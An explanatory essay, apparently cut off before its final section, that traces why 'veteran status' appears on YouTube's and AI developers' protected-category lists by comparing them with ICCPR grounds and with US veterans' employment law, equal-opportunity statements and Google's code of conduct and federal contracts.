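# Why veteran status appears on tech and AI protected-category lists

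## What the lists contain and why veteran status stands out

Online platforms' hate-speech policies prohibit content that attacks people over traits such as race or religion, and they usually list those traits. YouTube's list has nine entries, including veteran status, which does not appear in any general human-rights treaty.

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* lists protected categories alphabetically on nine lines. Five lines name a single trait: age, disability, immigration status, nationality and religion. Two combine several traits, one covering caste, ethnicity and race and the other covering sex, gender and sexual orientation. The last two are "Veteran Status" and "Victims of a major violent event and their kin". YouTube does not define veteran status there or specify whose armed forces count, so a retired Russian conscript appears to have the same protection as a retired US Marine.

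The rule bars content that promotes violence or hatred against people because of any of these attributes. YouTube's examples are template sentences with a blank for the group. A video that calls a veteran "scum of the earth" for being a veteran breaks the rule, as would the same insult aimed at someone for their religion. YouTube removes such videos and usually gives first offenders a warning. It can terminate a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. Documentaries, satire and other material with educational or artistic context may stay up.

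YouTube also includes veteran status when it shortens the list. Its question-and-answer page, *Standing up to hate*, gives seven examples of protected attributes: veteran status, race, religion, age, caste, gender and sexual orientation. It leaves out disability and nationality. The full list changes from time to time. Tubefilter's *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules* (2025) reported that YouTube had removed the words "gender identity and expression".

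### Protected characteristics and the rules that use them

A protected characteristic is a trait on the basis of which a law or policy forbids discrimination, harassment or hatred. People who share the trait are a protected group. In the United Kingdom, section 4 of the *Equality Act 2010* defines the term with a closed list of nine characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The list does not include veteran status. Americans more often use the term "protected class", and their lists tend to be longer. Ohio State University's teaching glossary entry *Protected class* lists seventeen, including both military status and veteran status. The university says its classes come from federal law, executive orders, federal agencies and its own policy.

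The same characteristics can appear in different kinds of rules. Rules against discrimination govern how people give or withhold things such as jobs, flats and pensions. An employer who rejects an applicant for being a veteran discriminates, even if nobody says anything hostile. Rules against hatred govern expression, so someone who posts that veterans are vermin breaks YouTube's hate-speech policy whether or not they have refused anyone a job. YouTube has a separate harassment policy for abuse of an identifiable individual.

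A usage policy sets out what an AI developer's customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, and its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. It forbids users to engage in or promote discriminatory practices, including those based on race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability. The list omits veteran status, political opinion and property, although the word "including" means the ban may also cover other attributes. Political opinions do appear elsewhere in the policy, in a ban on using biometric data to infer them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban "hate-based violence" but don't list any protected characteristics.

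Usage policies set terms for customers, and they also affect how developers build the models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes removing some policy-violating material from the training data and then training the model to refuse certain requests. Many other developers have said they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, to reduce outputs that would break their own policies. A list that a policy team wrote for customers can therefore influence what a model will write.

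### The treaty grounds

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is the natural international text to compare with these lists. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 16 December 1966, in the same resolution as the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966).

The ICCPR's general list of grounds appears in two articles. Article 2(1) requires states that join the treaty to secure its rights to everyone without distinction. Article 26 is broader and requires states to prohibit discrimination in their law generally, whether or not one of the treaty's own rights is at stake. In the General Assembly's text, both articles list the same grounds. These are race, colour, sex, language and religion, followed by political or other opinion, national or social origin, property, birth and "other status". The list is open because the words "such as" introduce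 the grounds as examples and "other status" is a catch-all.

The drafters varied this list according to each article's purpose. Article 4(1) allows states to suspend some rights in a public emergency, provided they do not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. It omits political opinion, property and the catch-all. Article 24(1), on the protection of children, includes property and birth but omits opinion and the catch-all.

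The provision on incitement is the narrowest. Article 20(2) of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* requires states to ban by law any advocacy of "national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Those are its only three grounds, so it does not cover hatred of women or disabled people.

*Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023) compared the hate-speech policies of eight platforms with standards including Article 20(2) and Article 19, which protects free expression and limits how states may restrict it. The paper found that the average number of protected characteristics in the policies had more than doubled since 2010, and veteran status was one of the few examples it gave of how broad the lists had become. A treaty binds states, not companies, but the paper notes that most of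 the eight platforms had publicly committed themselves to UN human-rights principles for business, which makes the comparison fair enough.

Article 20(2), though, sets only the minimum that states must ban, and nearly everything on YouTube's list goes beyond it, including sexual orientation and disability as well as veteran status. The longer list in Articles 2(1) and 26 is a better guide to what is unusual. That list concerns discrimination, but discrimination can include some speech. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 20* (2009), an official reading of the identical grounds in the sister treaty, treats harassment and incitement to discriminate as forms of discrimination.

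### YouTube's list beside the treaty's

| | YouTube's list | ICCPR Articles 2(1) and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Race, ethnicity | Race, colour |
| Shared | Religion | Religion |
| Shared | Sex, gender | Sex |
| Near match | Caste | Birth |
| Near match | Nationality | National origin |
| YouTube only | Age; disability; immigration status; sexual orientation; veteran status; victims of a major violent event and their kin | |
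| Treaty only | | Language; political or other opinion; social origin; property; "other status" |

Some of these pairings depend on interpretation. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights places ethnic origin under race and colour, and caste under birth because caste is a matter of descent. Nationality is harder to pair with national origin, which means the country or nation a person comes from. In *Ibrahima Gueye et al. v. France* (1989), the UN Human Rights Committee treated nationality as a separate matter that Article 26 does not list.

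Four of the six items that only YouTube lists are easy to explain. The treaty dates from 1966, and official bodies have since interpreted "other status" broadly. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has recognised disability, age and sexual orientation under that phrase, and holds that the sister treaty's rights apply to non-nationals regardless of legal status or documents. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also includes "other status", and the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) has a heading for immigration status under it. A platform that worked from current human-rights practice, and not just the 1966 text, could have arrived at all four.

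The two remaining groups are veterans and victims of violent events. The rest of YouTube's policy suggests why victims are listed. YouTube also forbids denying or minimising well-documented violent events, and its examples include the claim that the supposed victims were all actors in a "false flag", so the company evidently had a particular kind of video in mind. Veterans appear only once, in the list, and none of YouTube's examples concerns them. The company may have had a reason for including them, but it can't be inferred from the rule.

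### Could "other status" cover veterans?

Veteran status could qualify as an "other status" in human rights law. The Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *Prohibited grounds of discrimination* describes that phrase as open-ended. Under the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' criteria for adding a ground, the differential treatment must lack a reasonable and objective justification and be comparable in nature to treatment on the grounds already in the text. The Committee adds that recognition commonly goes to vulnerable groups that continue to experience marginalisation. The additional grounds it lists include disability, age, health, place of residence and economic situation. Veteran status is not among them, but the Committee stresses that the list is not exhaustive.

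Whether veterans as such would pass is arguable, and probably depends on whether a country honours its former soldiers or shuns them. Many of the worst-off veterans would not need veteran status as a separate ground. A veteran disadvantaged because of an amputated leg can already rely on disability, and the Committee's remarks on economic situation cover homelessness.

Former soldiers have won a case under Article 26, but on the ground of nationality rather than veteran status. Ibrahima Gueye and 742 other retired Senegalese members of the French Army complained that France had frozen their pensions at the level of 1 January 1975 and paid them less than French veterans. France replied that nationality was the sole criterion for the difference. The UN Human Rights Committee found no evidence of racial discrimination but treated nationality as an "other status". Because the Senegalese and French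 soldiers had given the same service, the Committee concluded that a later change of nationality could not justify a smaller pension.

The European cases offer no clearer precedent. In *Popović and Others v. Serbia* (2020), the applicants complained that civilians received worse disability benefits than military beneficiaries, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The Court's guide has a heading for "Status related to employment", where former soldiers would fit best, but none for veterans. Both cases concerned money from the state and had nothing to do with hatred.

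The treaty doesn't name veterans, but that is no reason not to protect them, so the question is why a drafter chose to name them. Being named matters more on YouTube than it would in a treaty, because YouTube's list has no "such as" or "other status". Its hate-speech policy therefore doesn't cover unlisted groups, though other rules may protect them. Under the treaty, a veteran can argue for inclusion, while a member of a political party doesn't need to. YouTube's list includes veterans but gives party members no basis for arguing that they are covered.

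In an undated leaflet with enforcement figures from late 2020, YouTube said it had based its definition of protected groups "on existing laws" and on consultation with experts in fields such as civil rights and hate speech. It did not name the laws, countries or experts. The leaflet also describes protected attributes as "intrinsic", which is hard to reconcile with veteran status because nobody is born a veteran, and in countries without conscription people become veterans by taking a job. If an acquired status like this can count as intrinsic, the word does not explain why political opinion does not count as well.

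The leaflet's two sources, laws and experts, correspond roughly to two explanations of the list. The first is that people at the company, or experts they consulted, concluded that veterans face hatred serious enough to call for a rule. If so, there should be some trace of the problem they had in mind, and the list should also include groups with an equally good claim to protection. The second is that the drafters drew on documents they had to hand. If so, there should be older lists, written for some other purpose, that include the same item in much the same words, and the newer list should share their gaps as well as their contents. The explanations can overlap, since legislators and personnel departments also judge who needs protection, and a drafter may agree with an item they copy. Which explanation accounts for the words "Veteran Status" on a video site's hate-speech page depends on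 where those words had appeared before.

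## How US employment law came to protect veterans

US law protected veterans at work decades before any website had a policy on hateful content. Congress added these protections in stages, usually when a war had left a new group of former soldiers needing jobs. The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 gave conscripts a right to return to their old jobs, and the Veterans' Preference Act of 1944 gave veterans an advantage in competing for government jobs. The Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1974 (VEVRAA) applies to federal contractors, which accept extra employment duties in return for selling goods or services to the US government. The Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act of 1994 (USERRA) bars almost all employers from discriminating based on military service.

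### Old jobs back, and a head start for new ones

The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 created the first US peacetime draft. It took men from their civilian jobs for what was supposed to be a year, and employers had little reason to keep those jobs open. Section 8 therefore required private employers to give a returning conscript his old position, or one of like seniority, status and pay, unless the business had changed so much that this was impossible or unreasonable. He had to apply promptly after his release, and the employer could not dismiss him without cause for a year after taking him back.

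The right restored only what a veteran had lost. In *Fishgold v. Sullivan Drydock* (1946), the Supreme Court compared seniority to an escalator that the veteran steps back onto at the point he would have reached if he had never left. The Court ruled against the veteran in that case because he wanted the shipyard to keep him on ahead of non-veterans with more seniority.

Preference in public hiring goes further, since it puts veterans ahead of other applicants who may be better qualified. It is also much older. The federal government had favoured veterans through scattered laws and policies since the Civil War, beginning with a resolution for disabled soldiers in March 1865. The Veterans' Preference Act of 1944 was the first comprehensive federal statute, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Congress passed it when millions of soldiers would soon return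 and need work. By the 1970s the federal government and about 41 states added points to veterans' civil service examination scores, usually five, or ten for a disabled veteran. With five extra points, a veteran who scored 84 would rank above a non-veteran who scored 88.

### Vietnam veterans and federal contractors

Neither Act did much for Vietnam veterans who had no job to reclaim and did not want to work for the government. Congress turned to private companies in October 1972. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-540* (1972) required contractors to promise, in every federal contract for goods or services, to give "special emphasis" to employing disabled veterans and veterans of the Vietnam era. Contractors had to list suitable openings with the local employment office, which had to refer these veterans first.

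A Vietnam-era veteran generally needed more than 180 days of active duty to qualify for protection, which ended 48 months after discharge. Congress presumably thought that veterans would have readjusted to civilian life by then.

VEVRAA strengthened the promise two years later. The conference text, the U.S. Senate's *Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1974* (1974), is mostly about other matters, such as student allowances, farm courses and education loans. Section 402 replaced "special emphasis" with a duty to "take affirmative action to employ and advance in employment" the same veterans. Affirmative action here means taking positive steps to recruit and promote people, beyond treating them fairly. The section also exempted small contracts. The cut-off was $10,000, according to a later rule from the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP, 2005), the part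 of the Labor Department that enforces VEVRAA.

President Ford vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode his veto (GI Justice, *A Legislative History of VEVRAA*). They disagreed over how much to raise education benefits. The White House (1974) wanted an increase of 18.2 per cent, and the bill provided 23 per cent.

The whole scheme is in title 38 of the U.S. Code, "Veterans' Benefits", alongside pensions and student grants, while the ban on race discrimination in employment is in title 42 with the other civil rights laws. VEVRAA's main section requires affirmative action but doesn't expressly ban discrimination. That ban comes from the Labor Department's regulations under the statute.

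### USERRA's test and the firing of Vincent Staub

After the draft ended in 1973, the armed forces depended on volunteers. Many were reservists with civilian jobs, who leave work for drills and training and sometimes for much longer. An employer can avoid this disruption by not hiring reservists. President Clinton signed the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act (USERRA) on 13 October 1994. Its purposes include encouraging part-time service, reducing the disruption to careers and prohibiting discrimination. It replaced the reemployment law that grew out of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940.

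The Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act (USERRA) bars employers from denying a person a job, reemployment, promotion or any other benefit of employment because that person belongs to a uniformed service, applies to join one, serves, "has performed" service or has an obligation to serve. The words "has performed", in section 4311 of title 38 of the U.S. Code, cover veterans. ADA National Network's *Vietnam Era Veterans’ Readjustment Assistance Act*, a guide to that act and USERRA, says that virtually all US employers must comply with USERRA, whether or not they have federal contracts.

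A court applies the ban in two steps. The employee must first show that military service was "a motivating factor" in the employer's action, as the statute puts it (quoted in Nager and Dorfman, 2011, *Supreme Court Rules That Employer Is Liable under USERRA for Discriminatory Acts*). Service need not have been the only reason, or even the main one. If the employee shows this, the employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose a shop fires a reservist whose manager hated covering for drill weekends. If the reservist had also been stealing from the till, and the shop can prove that it fires everyone who steals, the shop wins.

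USERRA's wording closely resembles that of other federal laws on workplace bias, as National Law Review's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* points out. But under USERRA's second step, an employer who would have made the same decision regardless of military service is not liable at all. Under the Civil Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1991, an employer who would have made the same decision regardless of race has still broken the law if race was a motivating factor, and escapes only some of the remedies.

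The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub took X-ray images of blood vessels at the hospital and served in the Army Reserve. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, complained that everybody else had to bend over backwards to cover his absences. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Staub v. Proctor Hosp., 562 U.S. ___, 131 S. Ct. 1186 (2011)* (2011), her boss, Michael Korenchuk, called Staub's military duties "a bunch of smoking and joking and a waste of taxpayers' money".

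Linda Buck, the hospital's vice president of human resources, fired Staub in April 2004 after Korenchuk told her that he had broken the terms of an earlier disciplinary warning. Staub said that the accusation was false and that hostility to his military service had motivated the warning. Nobody claimed that Buck shared this hostility. The jury still found that his military status had been a motivating factor and awarded him $57,640, but the federal appeals court overturned the award (Employer Law Report, *Supreme Court Upholds Cat's Paw Liability*, 2011). Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after the fable of the monkey who gets a cat to pull chestnuts out of the fire.

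The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for Staub. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, motivated by bias against the military, acts with the intent to cause a dismissal or similar penalty and the act is a proximate cause of that penalty, even if someone else makes the final decision. Staub still had to wait for his money, because the trial judge had told the jury to look for a motivating factor, a looser test than the Supreme Court's. The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the difference mattered.

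Korenchuk's remark was contemptuous, so the hostility that USERRA addresses is real. The two supervisors resented Staub's repeated absences as a serving reservist. Someone who left the army twenty years ago has no such absences. The statute protects that person too, but its best-known case is weak evidence that employers, let alone the public, hate people for being former soldiers.

### Who counts as a protected veteran

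The Jobs for Veterans Act, which President Bush signed on 7 November 2002, amended VEVRAA without changing its name. It raised the minimum contract from $25,000 to $100,000 and abolished the separate class of Vietnam-era veterans, according to OFCCP's *Affirmative Action and Nondiscrimination Obligations of Contractors and Subcontractors Regarding Disabled Veterans*. The changes applied to contracts from December 2003 onwards. By then the war had been over for 28 years, and the veterans Congress had meant to help when they were just out of uniform were approaching retirement. Most of them kept their protection because service during the Vietnam War still counts as wartime service.

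A "protected veteran" today is someone in at least one of four classes. The U.S. Department of Labor's *38 USC Sec. 4212* gives the statutory text, and DirectEmployers' *Protected Veteran* the fuller definitions of the first two:

- a disabled veteran, who has a right to compensation from the Department of Veterans Affairs or left active duty because of a service-connected disability
- a recently separated veteran, for three years after leaving active duty
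- a veteran who served on active duty during a war, or in a campaign or expedition that has its own campaign badge
- a veteran who took part in a military operation that earned an Armed Forces service medal.

The threshold in the statute is still $100,000, but the council that writes the government's purchasing rules has adjusted it to $200,000. *OFCCP Issues Final Rule Removing Disability Tracking and Utilization Goals*, by the law firm Williams Mullen, gives the previous figure as $150,000. Above the threshold, a contractor must list nearly all its openings with the state employment service, invite applicants to say whether they are protected veterans, and report each year how many it employs. It must also follow rules on notices and the wording of job advertisements.

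The four classes cover more people than they seem to, because the legal period of the "Persian Gulf War" began on 2 August 1990 and has never ended. The U.S. Department of Labor treats anyone who served on active duty in that period as a wartime veteran, wherever they served, unless they received a dishonourable discharge. Take a woman who spent four years as an army clerk in Texas and left in December 2016 with an honourable discharge, no disability and no qualifying medal. Her three years as a recently separated veteran ended in 2019, but VEVRAA still covers her as a wartime veteran, even though she never saw combat and probably thinks of herself as a peacetime veteran.

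VEVRAA doesn't cover some veterans who served between the end of the Vietnam era and August 1990, when the United States was legally at peace. The Vietnam era ended on 7 May 1975, according to the list of war periods that Warren County, New York, publishes for its veterans. The fighting in Lebanon, Grenada and Panama didn't legally end the peace, as the veterans' organisation VetsFirst notes, although people who took part may qualify through a campaign badge. A man who did a clerical job in Kansas from 1979 to 1983, with no disability or medal, therefore belongs to none of the law's four classes.

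Suppose both of them apply to a company with a $5 million federal contract, and the manager rejects them because he doesn't like ex-army people. Both can rely on USERRA, but only the woman can also complain to the Labor Department under VEVRAA. The company also had a duty to try to recruit veterans like her, but no such duty toward him. If they both apply to a restaurant with no government business, VEVRAA doesn't apply and USERRA protects them equally.

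The man from Kansas belongs to a shrinking group whose youngest members are now in their fifties. Almost anyone who has served on active duty since August 1990 and was not dishonourably discharged counts as a protected veteran.

### Helen Feeney and the cost of preference

A law that favours veterans in hiring puts other applicants at a disadvantage, and for most of the twentieth century those applicants tended to be women. Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts for twelve years and repeatedly took examinations for better jobs. In 1971 she got the second highest score for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners. The state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, and gave the job to a veteran with a lower score than hers. In 1973 she came third in another examination and was ranked below twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower than she had.

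Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed the merit tests above every non-veteran, rather than adding five or ten points to the veteran's score. The preference lasted for life, and veterans could use it each time they applied. The state had started in 1884 with a tie-breaker for Civil War veterans. In 1895 it exempted veterans from the tests altogether, but the state's highest court rejected the exemption, and the legislature then limited the preference to veterans who passed. Voters kept the system in a 1926 referendum, with 51.9 per cent of the vote.

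Feeney sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. She pointed out that more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. The state made 47,005 relevant permanent appointments between 1963 and 1973. About 14,500 of the men appointed (54 per cent) were veterans, compared with about 360 of the women (1.8 per cent). On each of fifty sample lists, veterans with lower scores had displaced at least one woman.

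A lower court twice ruled in her favour. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two, with Justices Marshall and Brennan dissenting. The majority accepted that the effect on women was severe and that legislators must have foreseen it. But it held that a law violates equal protection only if the legislature acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The majority concluded that Massachusetts had wanted to help veterans, since many men who were not veterans also lost out and women who had served got the same benefit as men.

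Feeney could not easily have turned to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 instead. Under Section 712, the Act's employment provisions do not repeal or modify any law that creates special rights or preference for veterans, and both sides in the case seem to have assumed that this ruled out a claim. The Act therefore banned sex discrimination in employment but left veterans' preference, one of the biggest obstacles to women in government jobs, in place.

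### How veteran status differs from race and religion

The Civil Rights Act protects people of every race and religion. A white worker can sue over race discrimination just as a Black worker can, and an atheist can sue a Christian employer over religious discrimination. The veterans' laws don't give nonveterans the same protection. USERRA bars an employer from rejecting an applicant for having served, but not for never having served. Governments may also prefer veterans openly. In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court described veterans as a group "perceived to be particularly deserving", while calling racial classifications presumptively invalid, whatever their motive.

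The reasons states gave for veterans' preference also have little to do with prejudice. The Court listed them as rewarding sacrifice, easing the move to civilian life, encouraging patriotic service, and attracting loyal and disciplined people to the civil service. Like a reward, protection under VEVRAA can be forfeited through a dishonourable discharge, whereas nobody can lose protection from race discrimination through bad conduct.

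Large federal contractors must still make special efforts to recruit veterans, but they no longer have any such duty on race or sex. The duty on race, and later sex, came from a 1965 presidential order that required contractors to take affirmative action. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Labor Department rescinded the regulations under it in August 2026. The duty to recruit veterans comes from a statute, the Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act (VEVRAA), which a president can't revoke. The department also issued a rule on veterans in August 2026, but it made only technical changes, according to the law firm Duane Morris, *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Requirements* (2026).

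USERRA doesn't quite fit this pattern, because it protects even people who have only applied to join the military and have earned nothing yet. Its ban on discrimination also takes much the same form as the ban on race discrimination. A list of things an employer may not hold against an applicant could therefore reasonably include military service next to race and religion. That list would summarize the law accurately, but it would not show that the entries are there for different reasons.

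### State laws

Many states had hiring preferences for veterans by the late nineteenth century, but their general anti-discrimination laws began to cover military service much later and in varying terms. The Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1980, protected people with an "unfavorable discharge from military service" unless the discharge was dishonourable. This comes closer to protection from stigma than anything in VEVRAA, because it helps people whose service ended badly. New York added "military status" to its Human Rights Law in 2003 and defined it as participation in the forces, which fits a reservist better than someone long retired.

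California matters most because Google and YouTube have their headquarters there. An older section of its Military and Veterans Code already protected serving members of the forces, but the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main law against discrimination at work, didn't include "military and veteran status" until 1 January 2014, nearly nine years after YouTube opened. A Californian company that named veteran status in a policy before then can't have copied it from that Act.

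The lists could have drawn on federal law, though its wording doesn't quite match "veteran status". USERRA protects people who have performed "service", and VEVRAA refers to "covered veterans". The closest match is in the Labor Department's guidance for contractors, where the department tells veterans that an employer may not refuse to hire them because of their "protected veteran status".

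## How the law became a standard sentence in job advertisements and staff rules

The regulations under VEVRAA require federal contractors to put a promise about veterans into their contracts, workplace notices and job advertisements, though neither VEVRAA nor USERRA requires a company to write a list of protected characteristics. Companies combined that promise with the ones they make under other employment laws to form the equal-opportunity statement, the sentence in US job advertisements and staff rules that lists the traits an employer says it will not discriminate on.

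### The contract clause, the notice and the advertisement

The wording comes from a standard clause about veterans that every federal contract covered by VEVRAA includes. The clause appears in section 60-300.5 of title 41 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Equal opportunity clause* (2021), and has twelve items. In the first, the company promises not to discriminate against protected veterans and to take affirmative action to hire and promote them. The promise covers pay, sick leave, training and the company's "social or recreational programs".

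The clause can bind a company that has never read it. The contract may only cite the regulation and add two sentences in bold type. The clause still applies if the parties forget to include these, or if there is no written contract. The contractor must also include the clause in its larger subcontracts and purchase orders, so it reaches suppliers that have never dealt with the government.

Item 9 requires contractors to post a notice where employees and job applicants will see it, in a form that the Labor Department's OFCCP prescribes. The notice states their rights and the company's duty to recruit and promote protected veterans. Contractors must give disabled veterans a version they can use, such as Braille or large print. A company that takes applications online must include an electronic notice with the application.

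Item 12 concerns job advertisements. Each one must state that all qualified applicants will receive consideration "without regard to their protected veteran status".

The current text comes from a rewrite that the Labor Department published on 24 September 2013. It took effect on 24 March 2014, according to *OFCCP compliance audits*, a page from NASWA, the association of state workforce agencies. The previous version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equal opportunity clause* (2012), already banned discrimination, but it listed each class of veteran separately and had no collective name for them. A parallel clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still named veterans of the Vietnam era. An employer who wanted to mention all these groups briefly needed a shorter phrase, and "veteran status" was an obvious choice.

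### One sentence from many laws

Contractors had a similar line to print about race and sex under Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order behind their affirmative action duties on those grounds. J. J. Keller's *Solicitations or advertisements for employees* (2026) reproduces the regulation, which let a contractor comply by stating that applicants would receive consideration regardless of race, color, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or national origin. This line opens with the same words as the veterans' line. Printing both would have been repetitive, so it made sense to merge them.

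Campbell Scientific, which makes measuring instruments, uses a paragraph in its contracts that merges three regulations: one on race and sex, one on veterans and one on disability. It first says that the regulations forbid discrimination against "protected veterans", the legal term, but the next sentence lists seven other traits and ends with "disability or veteran status". The company probably didn't write this itself, since many other contractors use the same words. The wording doesn't make much sense, because it requires affirmative action to employ people "without regard to" veteran status, and an employer can't make special efforts to recruit veterans without considering who is a veteran.

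Most of a typical statement comes from laws that apply whether or not an employer has federal contracts. Google's *Equal Opportunity*, a statement from before January 2025, is longer than most. Its items have these probable sources:

| Words in Google's statement | Law behind them |
|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| Creed | State laws, including New York's |
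| Gender | Title VII, which says "sex" |
| Sexual orientation, gender identity/expression | State laws, including California's; Executive Order 11246 from 2014; Title VII, as the Supreme Court read it in 2020 |
| Disability | Rehabilitation Act of 1973 for contractors; Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 for employers generally |
| Age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people from the age of 40 |
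| Genetic information | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 |
| Veteran status | USERRA; VEVRAA for contractors; some state laws |
| Marital status | State laws, including California's |
| Pregnancy or related condition (including breastfeeding) | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1978; California law on breastfeeding |
| Expecting or parents-to-be | No obvious statute, apart from the laws on pregnancy |
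| Criminal histories consistent with legal requirements | State and city "fair chance" hiring laws |
| Any other basis protected by law | A catch-all for everything else |

Veteran status has as good a legal basis as most of the other entries, and in one respect a better one, because USERRA applies to employers of any size, while Title VII applies only to those with at least 15 employees. A start-up with five employees therefore cannot legally reject an applicant for having been in the army.

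The shorter phrase, however, covers veterans whom VEVRAA leaves out, such as the clerk from Kansas. Someone could also read it as protecting people who never served, though a court would probably interpret it in light of the statutes.

Once a category is on such a list, a company has little reason to remove it. Deleting "veteran status" shortens the list by only two words and doesn't change what the law requires. It may also lead employees or journalists to ask why the company no longer wants to protect veterans, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might ask the same in court. An employer with offices in several states also saves effort by using one list that satisfies all of them, and few companies would want to rewrite every job advertisement whenever a federal contract starts or ends. This is an inference from the incentives, since companies rarely explain such lists, but it would explain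 why the statements keep growing.

### Two lists in Google's code of conduct

Staff rules contain these lists too. An early version of Google's code of conduct has two that don't match, a few lines apart in a chapter called "Respecting Each Other". Under "Equal Opportunity Employment", Google names thirteen traits on which it does not discriminate, and veteran status is not one of them. Under "Harassment and Discrimination", it names fifteen, with veteran status third, between color and religion.

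The longer list has the same thirteen traits in the same order, plus "veteran status" and "gender", so one list is almost certainly an edited copy of the other. The difference does not seem to reflect a policy. The longer list covers discrimination as well as harassment, so it applies to hiring anyway, and both lists end with a catch-all for any other characteristics that the law protects. "Gender" comes directly before "sex" and adds little to it. Most likely, somebody updated one copy of the list and forgot the other.

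The harassment rule also applied the list to speech as well as hiring decisions. It forbids "verbal, physical, or visual harassment", so an employee who kept insulting a colleague for having been a soldier could break it with words alone. The harassment rule had a weaker legal basis than the ban on hiring discrimination. In 2011 a federal appeals court held in *Carder v. Continental Airlines* that USERRA did not allow claims over a hostile workplace, but Congress amended the law later that year to allow them.

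A date would help to show which law the drafter of the code had in mind, but the copy in the online library of Globethics, an ethics organisation, is undated. Its file name contains "GOOG", Google's stock ticker, and 1288776, the number under which the Securities and Exchange Commission files the company's documents. The file therefore probably comes from a collection of securities filings and from after August 2004, when Google's shares began trading. The text also mentions AdWords, a name that Google dropped in 2018, so the code probably dates from between 2004 and 2018. An early date in that range seems more likely, given how much the code has changed since.

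Google's current code has a single list of fourteen traits that covers both discrimination and harassment. The list closely follows the old hiring list, but it adds "veteran status" after religion, drops "gender" as a separate item, and changes "gender identity" to "gender identity or expression".

The code still doesn't match the equal-opportunity statement in the table, though both included veteran status by then. The code lists ancestry and medical condition, two terms from California's employment law, where "medical condition" mainly means cancer or a genetic trait. The statement omits both terms but includes creed, genetic information and criminal histories. Google evidently did not keep one master list for all its employment documents.

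### When Google was a federal contractor

VEVRAA could explain the words "veteran status" in Google's code only if Google was a federal contractor when it wrote them. The best evidence comes from a dispute over pay records. OFCCP chose Google's headquarters for a routine audit in September 2015. In June 2016 it asked for a second set of pay data, from September 2014, and for employees' names and contact details, as JURIST's *Labor Department sues Google over fair compensation audit* (2017) reported. Google handed over a lot of material but refused some of the requests.

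The Department of Labor sued Google on 4 January 2017, seeking an order to cancel all of the company's government contracts and bar it from new ones if it did not comply. The department's announcement listed the grounds on which contractors may not discriminate, ending with disability and "status as a protected veteran". "As a federal contractor, we're familiar with our obligations", a Google spokesperson said, according to Constangy's *OFCCP sues Google for comp employee data*.

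The contract behind the audit was for advertising and marketing services to the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying. Google signed it on 2 June 2014, ten weeks after the rewritten veterans' clause took effect. By early 2017 the agency had paid Google about $600,000, according to FordHarrison's *ALJ Rules that OFCCP Exceeded its Authority in Demanding Certain Employee Compensation* (2017). That was a tiny amount for Google but well above VEVRAA's $100,000 threshold at the time. Google therefore had to include the line about protected veterans in its job advertisements from June 2014.

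The contract proved expensive for Google, which spent nearly $500,000 on the department's data requests and said that complying in full would cost more than $1 million. The administrative law judge hearing the case within the department said the contract was beginning to look as if it had a "poison pill". In July 2017 he cut back the requests and ordered Google to provide contact details for 5,000 employees instead of more than 25,000.

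The same order dealt with Google's earlier contracts, because the department wanted salary histories going back to the company's founding in 1998. Weissman's *Administrative Law Judge Winnows OFCCP's Data Request* reports that Google had been a covered contractor at various times between 2007 and 2012. The judge found no evidence that it had been one before 2007. An earlier contract may still have existed, but the department had a strong reason to look for one, since its claim to the older records depended on it.

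If Google wrote its early code in 2004 or 2005, VEVRAA probably did not require it to mention veterans. California's main employment discrimination law didn't cover them then either. USERRA did apply to Google, as to almost every other employer, and the drafter may have had it in mind. Or the drafter may have adapted a list from a law firm or another company, which could have included veterans because of someone else's federal contract. If the code dates from 2007 or later, Google's own contracts could be the source. "Veteran status" is a common phrase in American personnel documents, so its appearance in one of them does not show that the company had thought about veterans in particular.

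### After Executive Order 11246

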